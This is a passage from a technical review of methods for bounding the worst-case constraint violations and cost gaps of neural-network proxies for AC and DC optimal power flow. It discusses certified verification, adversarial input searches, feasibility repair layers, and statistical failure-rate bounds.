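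Training also used a simpler formula in place of the magnitude √(a² + b²), one that is never too low but can be 8% too high. With an upper limit of 1.06 pu, that error alone could make a normal voltage of 1.0 pu look like a violation of 0.02 pu. The final bounds used the true formula and the full α,β-CROWN verifier inside the binary search described in section 3, with a time limit of 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones.

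The table shows their results for the generators' active-power limits, in per unit.

| Buses | Proxy | Ordinary: test maximum | Ordinary: certified bound | With penalty: test maximum | With penalty: certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Set-point | 0.00 | 2.37 | 0.00 | 1.31 |
| 57 | Voltage | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | Set-point | 0.00 | 6.06 | 0.00 | 1.14 |
| 118 | Voltage | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
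| 300 | Set-point | 0.00 | 29.73 | 0.00 | 16.50 |
| 300 | Voltage | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | Set-point | 0.00 | 38.86 | 0.00 | 4.11 |
| 793 | Voltage | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

On the 793-bus grid, the ordinary set-point proxy had no generator violation in 5,000 tests, but the certified upper bound on its violation was 38.86 pu, or 3,886 MW on a 100 MVA base. That is 29% of the grid's nominal load. With the penalty, the bound fell to 411 MW.

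In the first row of numbers for this grid, the largest violation in tests is zero and the upper bound is 3,886 MW, so the true worst case lies somewhere between the two. Nobody has found an input that causes a violation as large as the bound, which might have been much lower if the verifier had run for longer. In the DC tests on a 793-bus grid, the upper bound was still about twice the largest known violation after five hours.

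Such bounds can be very loose for the ordinary voltage proxies. A bound of 3,820 pu is 382,000 MW, about 29 times the nominal load of the whole grid. The bound on voltage violations for these proxies was 53 pu, while the largest violation in the tests was 0.01 pu. Giraud and colleagues call verifying the generator limits "impractical" for voltage proxies trained without the penalty.

The AC equations do not cause the looseness for the set-point proxies. The generator outputs in the table come directly from a ReLU network, so the MILP from section 3 could in principle give the exact worst case. These networks have three hidden layers of up to 100 units and are larger than most of those in the DC tests, but a longer run would at least narrow the range.

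### Did the worst case fall, or only the bound?

The penalty lowered the certified bound in every row of the table. For the set-point proxies, it cut the bound by 45% on the 57- and 300-bus grids and by more than 80% on the other two. (Giraud and colleagues write "at least 55%", which doesn't match their figures.) For the voltage proxies, it cut the bound by between 90% and 99.9%.

The largest violation found in testing changed little or, in some cases, rose. For the voltage proxy on the 57-bus grid, it tripled from 0.10 to 0.30 pu, while the upper bound on the worst case fell from 68.89 to 0.73 pu. The true worst case is therefore between 0.10 and 68.89 pu for the ordinary network and between 0.30 and 0.73 pu for the penalised one. These ranges overlap, so the ordinary network might have the smaller worst case. The ranges also overlap in all the other rows.

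A smaller CROWN bound may partly mean that the network has become easier to verify. Xiao and colleagues trained networks for that purpose, and a penalty on CROWN bounds rewards the same property, because training can reduce the penalty either by making violations smaller or by finding weights for which CROWN's straight lines fit more closely.

The true worst case probably fell in many of these networks, since training against the exact worst case reduced it in the DC tests (section 4). But the AC figures don't show how much of a 99% reduction comes from a fall in the true worst case. Searching for bad inputs on both networks would help. The binary search already produces some bad inputs, but Giraud and colleagues report only the upper end of the interval.

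For an engineer who needs a guarantee, a proxy with a proved limit of 0.73 pu is more useful than one with a proved limit of 68.89 pu, even if their true worst cases are the same. The extra training time is also modest. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage proxy's training time rose from 19.9 to 28.3 hours, and the set-point proxy's did not increase.

The penalty averages the bounds over all generators, lines or buses of a given type, so a few large bounds can remain. On the 118-bus grid, the bound fell below 0.5% of capacity for more than 70% of the voltage proxy's generator limits, but it stayed much higher for a few generators.

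### What "verified" covers

Giraud and colleagues call their work the first complete verification of all operational constraints for large AC-OPF proxies. Verification here means computing a certified upper bound on violations of each type of limit, not showing that the proxy respects the limits. Even with the penalty, the voltage proxy for the 793-bus grid had a bound of 0.35 pu on voltage violations. With a lower limit of 0.94 pu, this bound would allow a voltage of 0.59 pu, which no operator would accept. Giraud and colleagues agree that the bound may have to be reduced further before wide use.

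A few bounds reached zero, which proves that no violation exists anywhere in the domain. The penalised voltage proxy for the 57-bus grid never overloads a line, and the penalised set-point proxy for the 118-bus grid never breaks a generator's voltage limit. The ordinary 57-bus voltage proxy also had no line overload in its tests, but its certified bound was 10.96.

The line-flow proof applies to the voltages the proxy predicts. In the tests, those voltages implied active loads that were wrong by 1.6% on average and reactive loads wrong by 3.5%. The real loads would produce slightly different flows, which could still overload a line with little spare capacity.

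The certified bounds also leave out the load mismatch, which Giraud and colleagues penalise during training but report only as an average over test cases. On the 793-bus grid, penalising the worst case greatly improved the certified bounds but increased the load mismatch. The average error for an individual load rose from 10.5% to 15.1% for active power and from 18.3% to 28.0% for reactive power.

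For set-point proxies, the quantities that the verifier can't bound are ones that the power flow solver calculates, including line flows. On the 300-bus grid, the largest line-flow violation in the tests was 1.20 pu for the ordinary network and 1.77 pu for the one with the penalty. These were the largest violations measured on this grid, and they have no certified limit.

Giraud and colleagues point out that an operator can clip a generator's set-point to its limits but cannot directly control line flows or most voltages. This makes the generator figures in the table less important than they look. But clipping only moves the error elsewhere (section 4), and with a set-point proxy the error moves to the slack generator.

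### Searching for real failures

A search for bad inputs gives a lower bound on the worst case, not an upper bound. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) searched for failures of CANOS-PF, a network with about 7.5 million parameters that predicts the state of a 14-bus grid. The network replaces the power flow calculation that an operator would use to check a decision, so an error can hide a violation. It is not an optimisation proxy, because it makes no decisions itself.

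Parker ran two kinds of search, both using a local solver on an optimisation problem that includes the network and the true AC equations. The first maximised the difference between the prediction and the true value at a chosen bus, and found errors of up to 3.7 pu in reactive power and 0.08 pu in voltage.

In the other search, Parker started from a training case and looked for the smallest change that would make the neural network miss a violation. A violation counted as missed if the predicted voltage was above the lower limit of 0.94 pu while the true voltage was 0.90 pu or less. In one case, changing the voltage set-point at a single generator bus by 0.04 pu, to 0.97 pu, was enough. The neural network then predicted an acceptable voltage at another bus where the true voltage was about 0.04 pu below the limit.

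The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, and most of these needed changes to no more than two inputs. The other 26 attempts don't show that the network is safe in those cases, because the solver searches only locally. Parker also kept all the loads fixed, and expects that letting them vary would turn up worse inputs.

The network's mean squared error averaged 0.0003 on the training data and 0.7 on the 87 inputs that the two searches produced, more than 2,000 times as much. As in the DC tests, the network did worst near the edge of its domain. Many of the bad inputs had generator voltages close to their lower limit of 0.94 pu, and Parker suggests adding more training cases in that region.

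### Measuring the damage in load shed

Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, study a proxy that chooses which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. An exact solver needs more than 15 hours to solve this problem on a 118-bus grid. They measure the harm from a bad choice as the load that must still be disconnected after operators have adjusted the generators to keep that amount as small as possible.

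Finding the worst case is then a two-level problem. The outer level looks for the loads, line risks and risk preference that lead to the most load shed, and the inner level finds the generator outputs that minimise it. Chevalier and colleagues replaced the AC equations in the inner problem with a convex relaxation, which can lower the computed load shed but never raise it. The relaxed inner problem can be rewritten as an equivalent maximisation, its dual, so both levels become one maximisation that a local solver can handle. The load shed at any solution it finds is a lower bound on the worst case.

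The experiments covered four network sizes, with up to 9.6 million parameters, on each of three grids. In all 12 cases, the search found a worse input than the worst of 100 random ones. The table shows the load shed for the smallest and largest networks after rounding each line to "on" or "off" and solving the true AC problem.

| Buses | Hidden units per layer | Worst of 100 samples | Optimised search |
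|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 32 | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| 14 | 2,048 | 2.05 | 2.35 |
| 24 | 32 | 5.78 | 20.79 |
| 24 | 2,048 | 7.30 | 18.97 |
| 118 | 32 | 23.07 | 28.18 |
| 118 | 2,048 | 27.22 | 38.68 |

Across all 12 cases, the search found between 1.1 and 3.6 times as much load shed as the samples and took at most about half a minute. But 100 samples is a weak benchmark, and a larger sample would have narrowed the gap. On the 118-bus grid, Chevalier and colleagues also had to discard and redraw samples for which the solver found no feasible way to run the grid after the switching. They regard these failures as a numerical problem, but some of the discarded samples may have been among the worst.

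The convex relaxation seems to have introduced very little error, since with the same lines switched off, it gave almost the same load shed as the true AC equations in every case. The main uncertainty is whether the local search found the worst inputs, and Chevalier and colleagues leave an upper bound to future work.

Load shed is also an imperfect measure of the proxy, because even a perfect solver would disconnect some customers when the fire risk is high, and the figures don't subtract that amount. A large value may therefore reflect a hard case instead of a bad decision. Running the exact solver on the few worst inputs would separate the two, but each case takes 15 hours or more on the 118-bus grid.

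## Does forcing the output to be feasible make worst-case measurement unnecessary?

A repair layer makes chosen constraints hold for every input, so their worst-case violation is zero by construction and doesn't need to be measured. But a bad prediction can still lead to a violation of a constraint that the layer leaves out, a worse objective value, or a correction that takes too long to finish, and each of these has a worst case too.

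The table shows what the main methods guarantee.

| Method | Holds exactly | Holds only if a calculation converges | Not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Limits on each predicted quantity | – | Power balance, line limits |
| Proportional rebalancing | Generator limits, power balance, reserves | – | Line limits, which have a price instead |
| Projection by a solver | – | Every constraint in the projection problem | Any constraint left out of it |
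| DC3 | Linear equations | Nonlinear equations, all inequalities | – |
| HardNet++ and similar methods | – | All constraints | – |
| Bisection inside a convex set | All constraints that define the set | – | – |

### Rebalancing

Clipping on its own moved the error into the power balance (section 4). Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2023), in *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch*, enforce generator limits and power balance together. If the predicted outputs p_i add up to less than the demand D, each generator moves up by the same fraction η of its remaining headroom:

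new output = p_i + η·(p_i^max − p_i), with η = (D − Σp_i)/(Σp_i^max − Σp_i).

Since η is between 0 and 1, no generator exceeds its maximum. The layer corrects a surplus the same way in the other direction. This requires only that the first prediction respects the generator limits, which clipping ensures, and that total capacity covers demand. A second layer shifts output between generators until enough spare capacity remains in reserve, and it fails only when no feasible dispatch exists.

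Line limits stay soft (section 1), and each megawatt of overload costs $1,500, based on the price that the US grid operator MISO uses.

In the example from section 1, suppose the network sets generator A to 100 MW and generator B to 30 MW, 20 MW short of the town's demand. If their maximum outputs are 200 and 130 MW, both have 100 MW of headroom, so rebalancing adds 10 MW to each. Demand is now met and both generators are within their limits, but the line, which was already full, is overloaded by 10 MW. Generation costs €4,200 an hour, less than the optimal €4,500. At €1,500 per megawatt, the overload adds €15,000, so the total is €19,200 and the optimality gap is 327%.

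A repair layer works much better if the network trains with it. Chen and colleagues also added theirs to plain networks that had already been trained on solver solutions. On six grids with 300 to 30,000 buses, these networks had mean optimality gaps of 4% to 58%, compared with 0.3% to 1.4% for networks trained with the layer. Replacing the layer with an exact projection hardly changed the plain networks' gaps. Both repairs give a feasible answer, but the cost of that answer depends mostly on the network's prediction.

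### Projection and bisection

Projection replaces the prediction with the nearest feasible point, which a solver has to find. *DeepOPF* (2019), the predecessor of *DeepOPF+*, tests each output for feasibility and runs a projection only if the test fails. For DC-OPF, the projection is a linear program, but it is still slow compared with rebalancing. On the 30,000-bus grid, Chen and colleagues measured 18 milliseconds for a projection and 6 microseconds for their rebalancing layer.

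When the constraints are nonconvex, projecting a prediction onto the feasible set may be as hard as solving the original problem (*Risk-Aware Control and Optimization for High-Renewable Power Grids*, 2022). Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026) still include an optimisation step in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*. Their network starts from a DC-OPF solution and predicts how to change the generators' set-points, and an optimisation model then restores an AC-OPF solution. The training objective includes the distance that this model has to move the prediction. The feasibility guarantee comes from the optimisation model, so it holds only when that model is solved successfully.

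Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026) avoid a solver by replacing the nonconvex feasible set of a distribution grid with a convex set that lies entirely within it. For each input, a rule gives a point certified to be inside this smaller set. If a prediction falls outside, bisection along the straight line between the prediction and the certified point finds a feasible point close to the edge. One end of the remaining interval is always feasible, so bisection can stop early and still return a feasible point. However, the smaller set may exclude the cheapest solutions.

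### Iterative correction

In *DC3*, Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021) use a network to predict some of the variables and solve the equality constraints for the rest, either by a formula or, for AC-OPF, by Newton's method. A correction step then uses gradient steps to reduce the inequality violations while keeping the equality constraints satisfied. These gradient steps are guaranteed to converge for linear constraints. For other constraints, Donti and colleagues expect them to converge in practice because training brings the starting point close to the feasible set.

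Even a correction that is guaranteed to converge can leave constraints violated after a fixed number of steps. In the 2023 tests by Chen and colleagues, all the constraints were linear and DC3 took 200 steps. On a 6,470-bus model of the French grid, only 6% of test cases met the power balance to within 0.0001 pu. All the models in this comparison enforce the generator limits, so any violation left after the correction appears as a power imbalance. The typical imbalance was small, about 11 MW on a grid with a demand of 97,000 MW.

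Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, correct all constraints together. Each step is

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r,

where r lists the current violations, J describes how each constraint responds to a small change in y, and ε is a damping factor that keeps the steps short. For a single limit y ≤ 1 with ε = 1, every step halves the violation.

Goertzen and colleagues prove that violations shrink exponentially under three conditions. The constraints must change smoothly enough, the total violation must too, and the total violation must never level off while some constraint is still violated, because the correction could get stuck there. According to *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening*, a follow-up from the same group, these conditions do not directly cover AC-OPF.

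Even where the conditions hold, the violation left after a fixed number of steps depends on the raw network's worst case. In the halving example, ten steps reduce a violation of 0.5 to 0.0005, but a violation of 500 only to about 0.5. A guarantee for the whole input domain therefore still needs an upper bound on the violation before repair. The bound can be loose, since one that is 1,000 times too high adds only ten steps in the example.

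The follow-up also speeds up each step by skipping limits that are far from being reached. On the 118-bus grid it kept an average of 21.5 of the 372 line-flow constraints per step, and a case took 6.1 milliseconds instead of 34.4. But it processes cases in batches and keeps a limit for the whole batch if any case comes close to it. The answer to one input can therefore depend on which other inputs are in the batch. The violation is then no longer a function of x alone, and a worst-case search has to cover every possible batch. Running one case at a time avoids the problem but is somewhat slower.

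Results can also differ greatly between problems. *Only Project Once* (Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge, 2026) compared several correction methods on AC-OPF for a 57-bus grid with 576 constraints. The maximum violation, averaged over ten training runs, was 0.0053 for DC3 and 0.0015 for the paper's own method, which trains with a single correction step and penalises how far that step moves the output. FSNet, whose violations were tiny in the synthetic test in section 2, produced no feasible answers here, and two other recent methods, SnareNet and ENFORCE, did not converge. Aebersold and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and the developers of those methods might have found better settings, but an engineer applying one of them to a new grid would be in the same position as Aebersold and colleagues.

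### Margins that depend on the worst case

Tighter limits in training (section 1) can make repair unnecessary, but only if the margin is at least as large as the network's worst error. Zhao and colleagues therefore compute that error over the input domain. If it is larger than the margin, they double the width of the network and try again. This approach uses worst-case measurement, and it is slow. Chen and colleagues cite a training time of more than a week for a 300-bus grid.

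Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees*, derive the margin algebraically, as a bound on the largest violation. An engineer can tighten the limits by this amount during training. Their network imitates one step of an iterative method for distribution grids. The method needs measured or calculated voltages and currents at every step, so it is closer to a controller than to a proxy that outputs a solution in one step.

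### The worst-case optimality gap

If the output is always feasible, the next thing to measure is how much it can cost. The 2024 study by Chen and colleagues computes the worst-case optimality gap in dollars,

max over x in X of [c(x, f(x)) − c(x, y*(x))].

The difficulty is that the optimal decision y*(x) is itself the solution to an optimisation problem. Venzke and colleagues handled this by adding the optimality conditions of DC-OPF to the MILP, which made the MILP much slower to solve (section 4).

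Chen and colleagues prove that the optimality conditions are unnecessary for this calculation. The solver can choose any feasible y:

max over x in X and feasible y of [c(x, f(x)) − c(x, y)].

For a given x, the difference is largest when c(x, y) is smallest, which happens at the cheapest feasible y, y*(x). In the example above, the proxy's plan costs €19,200, which is €14,700 more than the optimal plan. A plan that runs A at 90 MW and B at 60 MW is also feasible, but it costs €4,800, so the difference is only €14,400. For the same reason, if the solver stops early, any feasible pair (x, y) it has found still gives a valid lower bound.

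On a 1,354-bus grid, this reduced the number of binary variables from 7,281 to 1,353. The shorter problem also works when the original one is nonconvex and has no usable optimality conditions. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this on the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

Because line limits are soft in this study too, the gap combines extra generation cost with extra overload, and the results don't separate them. Venzke and colleagues, who did not penalise violations, found only a small worst-case excess cost on the 118-bus grid (section 4). The cost gap can be much larger when overloads are penalised. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (the last two also worked on the 2024 study) report worst-case gaps above 100% for proxies whose average gap is under 1%.

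### A check with nested domains

Chen and colleagues computed the gap for six input domains of increasing size. All loads share a common factor, which varies around 100% by up to the amount in the first column below. Each load can also vary individually by another 5 percentage points. The table shows the gap for the 300-bus grid in thousands of dollars.

| Range of the common factor | Gradient search | Best MILP solution | Certified upper bound |
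|---|---|---|---|
| ±0% | 545 | 546 | 546 |
| ±1% | 562 | 564 | 564 |
| ±2% | 572 | 572 | 572 |
| ±5% | 572 | 651 | 651 |
| ±10% | 572 | 597 | 3,820 |
| ±20% | 572 | 583 | 9,290 |

The MILP figures for the two largest domains are only lower bounds on the worst case, because the solver ran out of time. The figures fall from 651 to 597 and then to 583 as the domain grows, but the true worst case cannot fall. Every input in the ±5% domain is also in the ±10% domain, so the worst case over the larger domain must be at least 651. Reading the figures as worst cases would wrongly suggest that the proxy is safer on a wider range of loads.

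The check also improves the results without further computation. The true gap is between $651,000 and $3.82 million for the ±10% domain, and between $651,000 and $9.29 million for the ±20% domain. Starting the solver from the worst input of the next smaller domain would have prevented the inconsistency, and anyone who publishes worst-case figures for several domains can do this. Readers can apply the check to any table of such figures.

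The gradient search did much worse here than in section 4. It found nothing above $572,000 in any of the four larger domains. On the 118-bus grid with a range of ±20%, it found a gap of about $6,000, but the exact worst case was about $69,000. A likely reason is that the overload penalty is zero, and so has no gradient, wherever no line is overloaded (section 3). Searching on the unclipped line margins as well might help.

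On the 1,354-bus grid, by contrast, the gradient search found larger gaps than the solver did on its own, and the solver never finished. For the widest domain, the worst case is between $579,000 and $236 million, a range too wide to be useful to an operator.

### How far the repair has to move the answer

The repair distance, from the network's raw output to the nearest feasible point (section 1), matters because fast repair methods often rely on a good start. *Risk-Aware Control and Optimization for High-Renewable Power Grids* describes procedures that restore feasibility quickly and at low cost, and calls it crucial that the prediction is already almost feasible and almost optimal. The worst-case repair distance shows whether that is true over the whole domain:

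max over x in X of [min over feasible y of ‖f(x) − y‖].

The shortcut for the cost gap doesn't work here, because a solver free to choose any feasible y would choose the farthest one, and the resulting distance would be far too high. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* (Tekeler, 2026) instead uses duality to turn the inner minimum into an equivalent maximum, much as Chevalier and colleagues did for load shed (section 5). The resulting problem is nonconvex even though DC-OPF is linear.

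Tekeler found the exact worst-case repair distance for grids with 3 and 14 buses. On a 37-bus grid, the gap between the upper bound and the best solution was at least 55%. The cost-gap calculation, by contrast, reached exact answers on a 300-bus grid, at least for the smaller domains. There is therefore not yet a proved limit on the repair distance for grids of realistic size.

### Checking each answer as it arrives

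A proxy doesn't have to be good on every input if the system can recognise a bad answer and replace it. Constraint violations are easy to recognise because the computer can check the answer against every limit. It is harder to tell whether the answer costs too much, because the optimal cost is unknown until a solver has run.

Klamkin and colleagues (2025) solve this with a second network. Every linear program has a dual problem, and any feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the optimal cost. One network predicts a dispatch and the other predicts a dual solution. Formulas then complete both predictions so that they are feasible. The duality gap is the cost of the dispatch minus the lower bound. This gap can't be smaller than the true optimality gap, so if it is within the tolerance, the system accepts the dispatch. Otherwise, the system calls a conventional solver.

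In the two-generator example, a dual solution consists of a price for power in the town and a value for capacity on the line. Prices of €49.50 and €29.50 give the lower bound

49.5·150 − 29.5·100 = €4,475.

A dispatch of 99 MW from A and 51 MW from B costs €4,530. The duality gap is €55, or 1.2% of the lower bound, so the dispatch passes at a tolerance of 2%. With less accurate prices of €48 and €28, the lower bound is €4,400 and the gap is 3.0%. The system would then call the solver even though the dispatch is only 0.7% above the optimum. A poor dual prediction can cause an unnecessary solver call like this one, but it cannot make the system accept a dispatch more than 2% above the optimum.

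Klamkin and colleagues tested the system on 240,000 cases for each of three grids, including some with heavy load. At a tolerance of 2%, the version trained for a tolerance of 1% was 1,100 to 2,200 times as fast as the solver alone. The comparison favours the solver by assuming that 24 processors share the work perfectly, but the networks ran on a powerful graphics processor.

They don't report how often the system called the solver, but their running times allow a rough estimate. On the 9,241-bus grid, the solver alone took 711 seconds and the networks took 0.64 seconds. A speed-up of 925 at a 1% tolerance means a total of 0.77 seconds, which leaves 0.13 seconds for the solver, enough for about 0.02% of the cases. The share of cases sent to the solver rises quickly when the tolerance is stricter than the one used in training. On the 1,354-bus grid, the networks trained for a 1% tolerance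 gave a speed-up of only 1.9 at 0.5%, so roughly half the cases must have gone to the solver.

### What a fallback depends on

Klamkin and colleagues consider offline verification too pessimistic as a screening test (section 4), and for their own system this is reasonable. The system's optimality gap never exceeds the tolerance, however bad the network's worst prediction is, so it would be a mistake to reject the system because of that prediction. This argument applies only if the fallback works, which depends on three things that a test of the network alone does not cover.

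The check must never accept a bad answer. A duality-gap check meets this requirement for the linear program, but that program treats line limits as soft, so they can be exceeded at a penalty. If a grid costs $1 million an hour to run, a 2% tolerance allows a gap of $20,000, which could cover the penalty for 13 MW of extra overload at $1,500 per megawatt. An operator who regards line limits as hard has to check them separately. Aebersold and colleagues note that every repair method defines feasibility by the model that evaluates the constraints, so an error in that model also makes the guarantee wrong. Run-time checks have the same limitation, and one based on DC-OPF can't detect a voltage problem. A neural network is also a poor substitute for the exact equations in a check, as the voltage violations missed in Parker's study show (section 5).

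The solver must also finish in time. It easily does for the linear problem, since the times above imply about 0.07 seconds per case on one processor, even for 9,241 buses. AC-OPF takes longer, especially under heavy load (section 2). An exact solver takes so long on the line-switching problem in section 5 that an operator with minutes to decide cannot fall back on it. Proxies are most attractive for such problems, and there a bound computed in advance is still the only guarantee, unless the operator has a simpler action known to be safe.

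Finally, an operator needs to know how often the system calls the solver under stress, because an average can hide a cluster of failures. The 240,000 cases mimic 10,000 scenarios for each of 24 hours. If the networks failed in every scenario for one hour, such as the evening peak, the solver would need about 30 seconds on the 9,241-bus grid, and the speed-up would fall from over 1,000 times to about 23. That slowdown may be acceptable in a planning study, but a risk analysis that has to finish within a few seconds would be late at the hour when the operator most needs it.

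## Is the worst case too pessimistic, and can probabilities replace it?

A worst-case figure comes from a single input, which may never occur in operation. Klamkin and colleagues consider verification in advance too pessimistic (section 6), and the input domains in many studies partly support this objection. For example, Giraud and colleagues tested their AC-OPF proxies on loads with a correlation of 0.75, to reflect how real loads rise and fall together, but their certified bounds cover a box in which every load varies independently.

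The 793-bus grid has 503 loads. Suppose these are equal in size and split evenly between north and south, as in the example in section 2. The difference between the two halves' average load levels would then have a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points in the test samples. The box allows a difference of up to 40 points, or about 100 standard deviations. If the worst violation occurs at that extreme, it is a poor guide to ordinary operation.

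### Inputs that don't follow the sampling distribution

An attacker who can falsify the input data chooses the input, so it doesn't matter how likely that input is in normal operation. Parker's search for missed voltage violations (section 5) usually had to change only one or two inputs. Its success rate varied widely between starting cases, so an attacker could wait for a vulnerable one. Klamkin and colleagues themselves conclude from earlier worst-case studies that proxies are "not immune to adversarial attacks".

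Faults and extreme weather can also produce unusual inputs. A broken meter can report one load at 60% while its neighbours are at 100%. A storm can cut off customers along the coast while a cold spell raises demand inland, even if demand in the two regions normally rises and falls together. These are reasons to use a domain wider than the historical record, but not necessarily the whole box.

### Narrowing the domain

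Since a MILP can search any domain with linear boundaries (section 3), an engineer can limit how far the loads may drift apart. Let x_i be load i as a share of its reference value, and let γ be a common factor that the solver is free to choose. The inequalities

γ − 0.05 ≤ x_i ≤ γ + 0.05

keep every load within 5 percentage points of the common factor. Chen and colleagues used a domain of this kind for their cost gaps (section 6).

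How much this helps depends on the network. Suppose 100 loads can each vary by 20 percentage points either way, and each contributes up to 1 MW to the error in a generator's output, in proportion to its deviation. If half the loads raise the error when they rise and the other half lower it, the worst error in the box is 100 MW. The common factor cancels, so the correlation limit reduces the worst error to 100 × 5/20 = 25 MW. If all the loads push the error in the same direction, the worst input is a system-wide peak, which the limit still allows, so the worst error stays at 100 MW.

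Historical data can also determine the shape of the domain. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes how to learn a polytope, a region with flat sides, that contains a new data point with at least a chosen probability. The paper uses these sets for robust decisions, but they would suit verification too. If a new input falls outside the polytope with probability at most 1%, and the worst-case violation inside is 20 MW, the chance of a violation above 20 MW is at most 1%, though how large such a violation could be remains unknown.

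Giraud and colleagues tested how their bounds depend on the domain for the networks trained with a worst-case penalty, trimming up to 20 percentage points from each end of every load's range. For the set-point proxies, nearly all the bounds fell close to zero, and the largest remainder was 5% of the original bound. For the voltage proxies, large bounds remained even on very small domains.

Unlikely inputs can't explain the bounds that remained. Trimming the full 20 points leaves a single input, with every load at 80%. Running the network on that input gives the exact violation, so any excess in the bound there comes from the verifier. An engineer can use this test to tell whether a high bound comes from a loose verifier or too wide a domain.

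### Outages and new grid layouts

Neither worst-case nor dataset-based figures cover inputs outside the domain. Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed grid with every line in service. Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 60 MW, together carry 100 MW from a power station to a town. If one fails, the other has to carry all 100 MW, which is 40 MW over its rating. The loads haven't changed, so a proxy that receives only loads returns the same dispatch. A certificate for the intact grid doesn't rule out this overload.

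An engineer could repeat the calculation for each line's outage, which would take 186 more runs on the 118-bus grid. Tests on samples can include changed grids more easily. Jin and colleagues test their models on grid layouts both seen and unseen in training, but their violation score is an average (section 1).

### Inputs with no feasible solution

Every proxy violates some limit at an input with no feasible solution, so evaluators can either exclude such inputs from the domain or subtract the unavoidable violation.

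Zhao and colleagues exclude infeasible inputs by defining the domain as a polytope in which every input has an optimal solution, but someone then has to show that the chosen polytope has this property. Simple screening rules are easier to apply but can remove too much. *Benchmarking Hybrid Quantum-Classical Algorithms for Power Grid Optimization Problems* (2026) discards a case if, for example, the generators' total reactive-power capacity is less than 1.2 times the total reactive load. With a factor of 1.0, this rule would remove only cases that are certainly infeasible. The factor of 1.2 helped remove every infeasible case from the paper's datasets, but it also discards cases with up to 20% spare capacity, some of which the grid could probably have served.

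Inputs near the edge of the feasible region can determine the result of a test. In *A Neural Network Framework for Discovering Closed-form Solutions to Quadratic Programs* (2025), the model for a 6-bus grid met the optimality conditions almost exactly at up to 1.625 times the base load. Errors appeared at 1.75 times and above, even though a solver had filtered out the infeasible inputs. These errors came from inputs near the edge of the feasible region and almost vanished when those inputs were removed from the test set. But the removed inputs had feasible solutions, so an operator would still need good answers to them.

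*PFΔ* (2025), a benchmark for power flow models, deliberately includes cases at the maximum load the grid can carry, which it finds by raising the load step by step.

The alternative is to keep infeasible inputs and measure the excess violation. Write v(x, y) for the largest line overload that decision y causes at input x, and let y range over all decisions that meet the power balance and the generator limits. For a proxy that also meets those constraints, the worst-case excess is

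max over x in X of [v(x, f(x)) − min over y of v(x, y)].

In the two-generator example from section 1, suppose the town needs 240 MW and generator B can produce at most 130 MW. The line, rated at 100 MW, then has to carry at least 110 MW, so an overload of at least 10 MW is unavoidable. A proxy that overloads the line by 12 MW therefore has an excess of only 2 MW.

The shortcut that Chen and colleagues use for the cost gap (section 6) also works for the inner minimum. For DC-OPF, it adds only a second decision and some linear inequalities to the MILP. *QCQP-Net* (2024) applies a similar idea when training AC-OPF proxies. If the power flow equations have no solution, it uses the state that violates the power balance least.

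Infeasible inputs will still occur in operation. A solver can report that a problem is infeasible, and operators can then disconnect some load, but a proxy returns a dispatch regardless. *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization* (2025) describes a system that detects infeasible DC-OPF cases and suggests adjustments to make them feasible. A proxy without a solver as backup would need a similar detector, which would have to be tested separately.

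### Bounds on the failure rate

If the sampling distribution matches operation, an engineer can bound how often the proxy fails instead of how badly it could fail. Let p be the true failure rate and p̂ the rate observed in n tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This assumes independent draws and a network that was final before the test. With 5,000 clean tests and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on p of 1.7%, whereas the 3/n rule from section 2 gives 0.06%. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 4.2 million clean tests to reach 0.06%, because it has to hold for every possible failure rate, including rates near 50%, where the results vary most. For a proxy that rarely fails, the exact binomial calculation behind the 3/n rule gives a much tighter limit.

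Work on learned controllers often uses Hoeffding's inequality. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), a network passes if the bound implies that a large enough share of simulated runs succeed. Otherwise, the procedure adds samples and tests again. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If the probability of a false pass is at most δ = 5% per attempt, it could be as high as 50% over ten attempts. Dividing δ by the maximum number of attempts corrects for this, and for ten attempts it widens the margin by only a third.

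*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) counts a simulated run as a success only if the error stays within a set tolerance at every step. The same approach would help with grid data, where consecutive cases are not independent. An engineer could draw independent days and count a day as a failure if any of its 288 dispatches breaks a limit. If 1,000 sampled days have no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.3% of days, or about one day a year.

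Some reliability targets are far stricter. *Line failure probability bounds for power grids* (2016) gives 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ as examples of thresholds an operator might set for the probability of a line overload. Showing that a proxy meets these thresholds would take about 300,000 and 3 million tests, respectively, without a single overload.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a limit on the size of the next violation. The engineer runs the proxy on n calibration inputs, sorts the violations from smallest to largest and takes the kth value, where

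k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The next violation is no larger than this value with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 inputs and α = 1%, k is 990, so the limit is the tenth-largest violation. With α = 0.1%, it is the largest. For any smaller α, 999 inputs are too few to give a limit.

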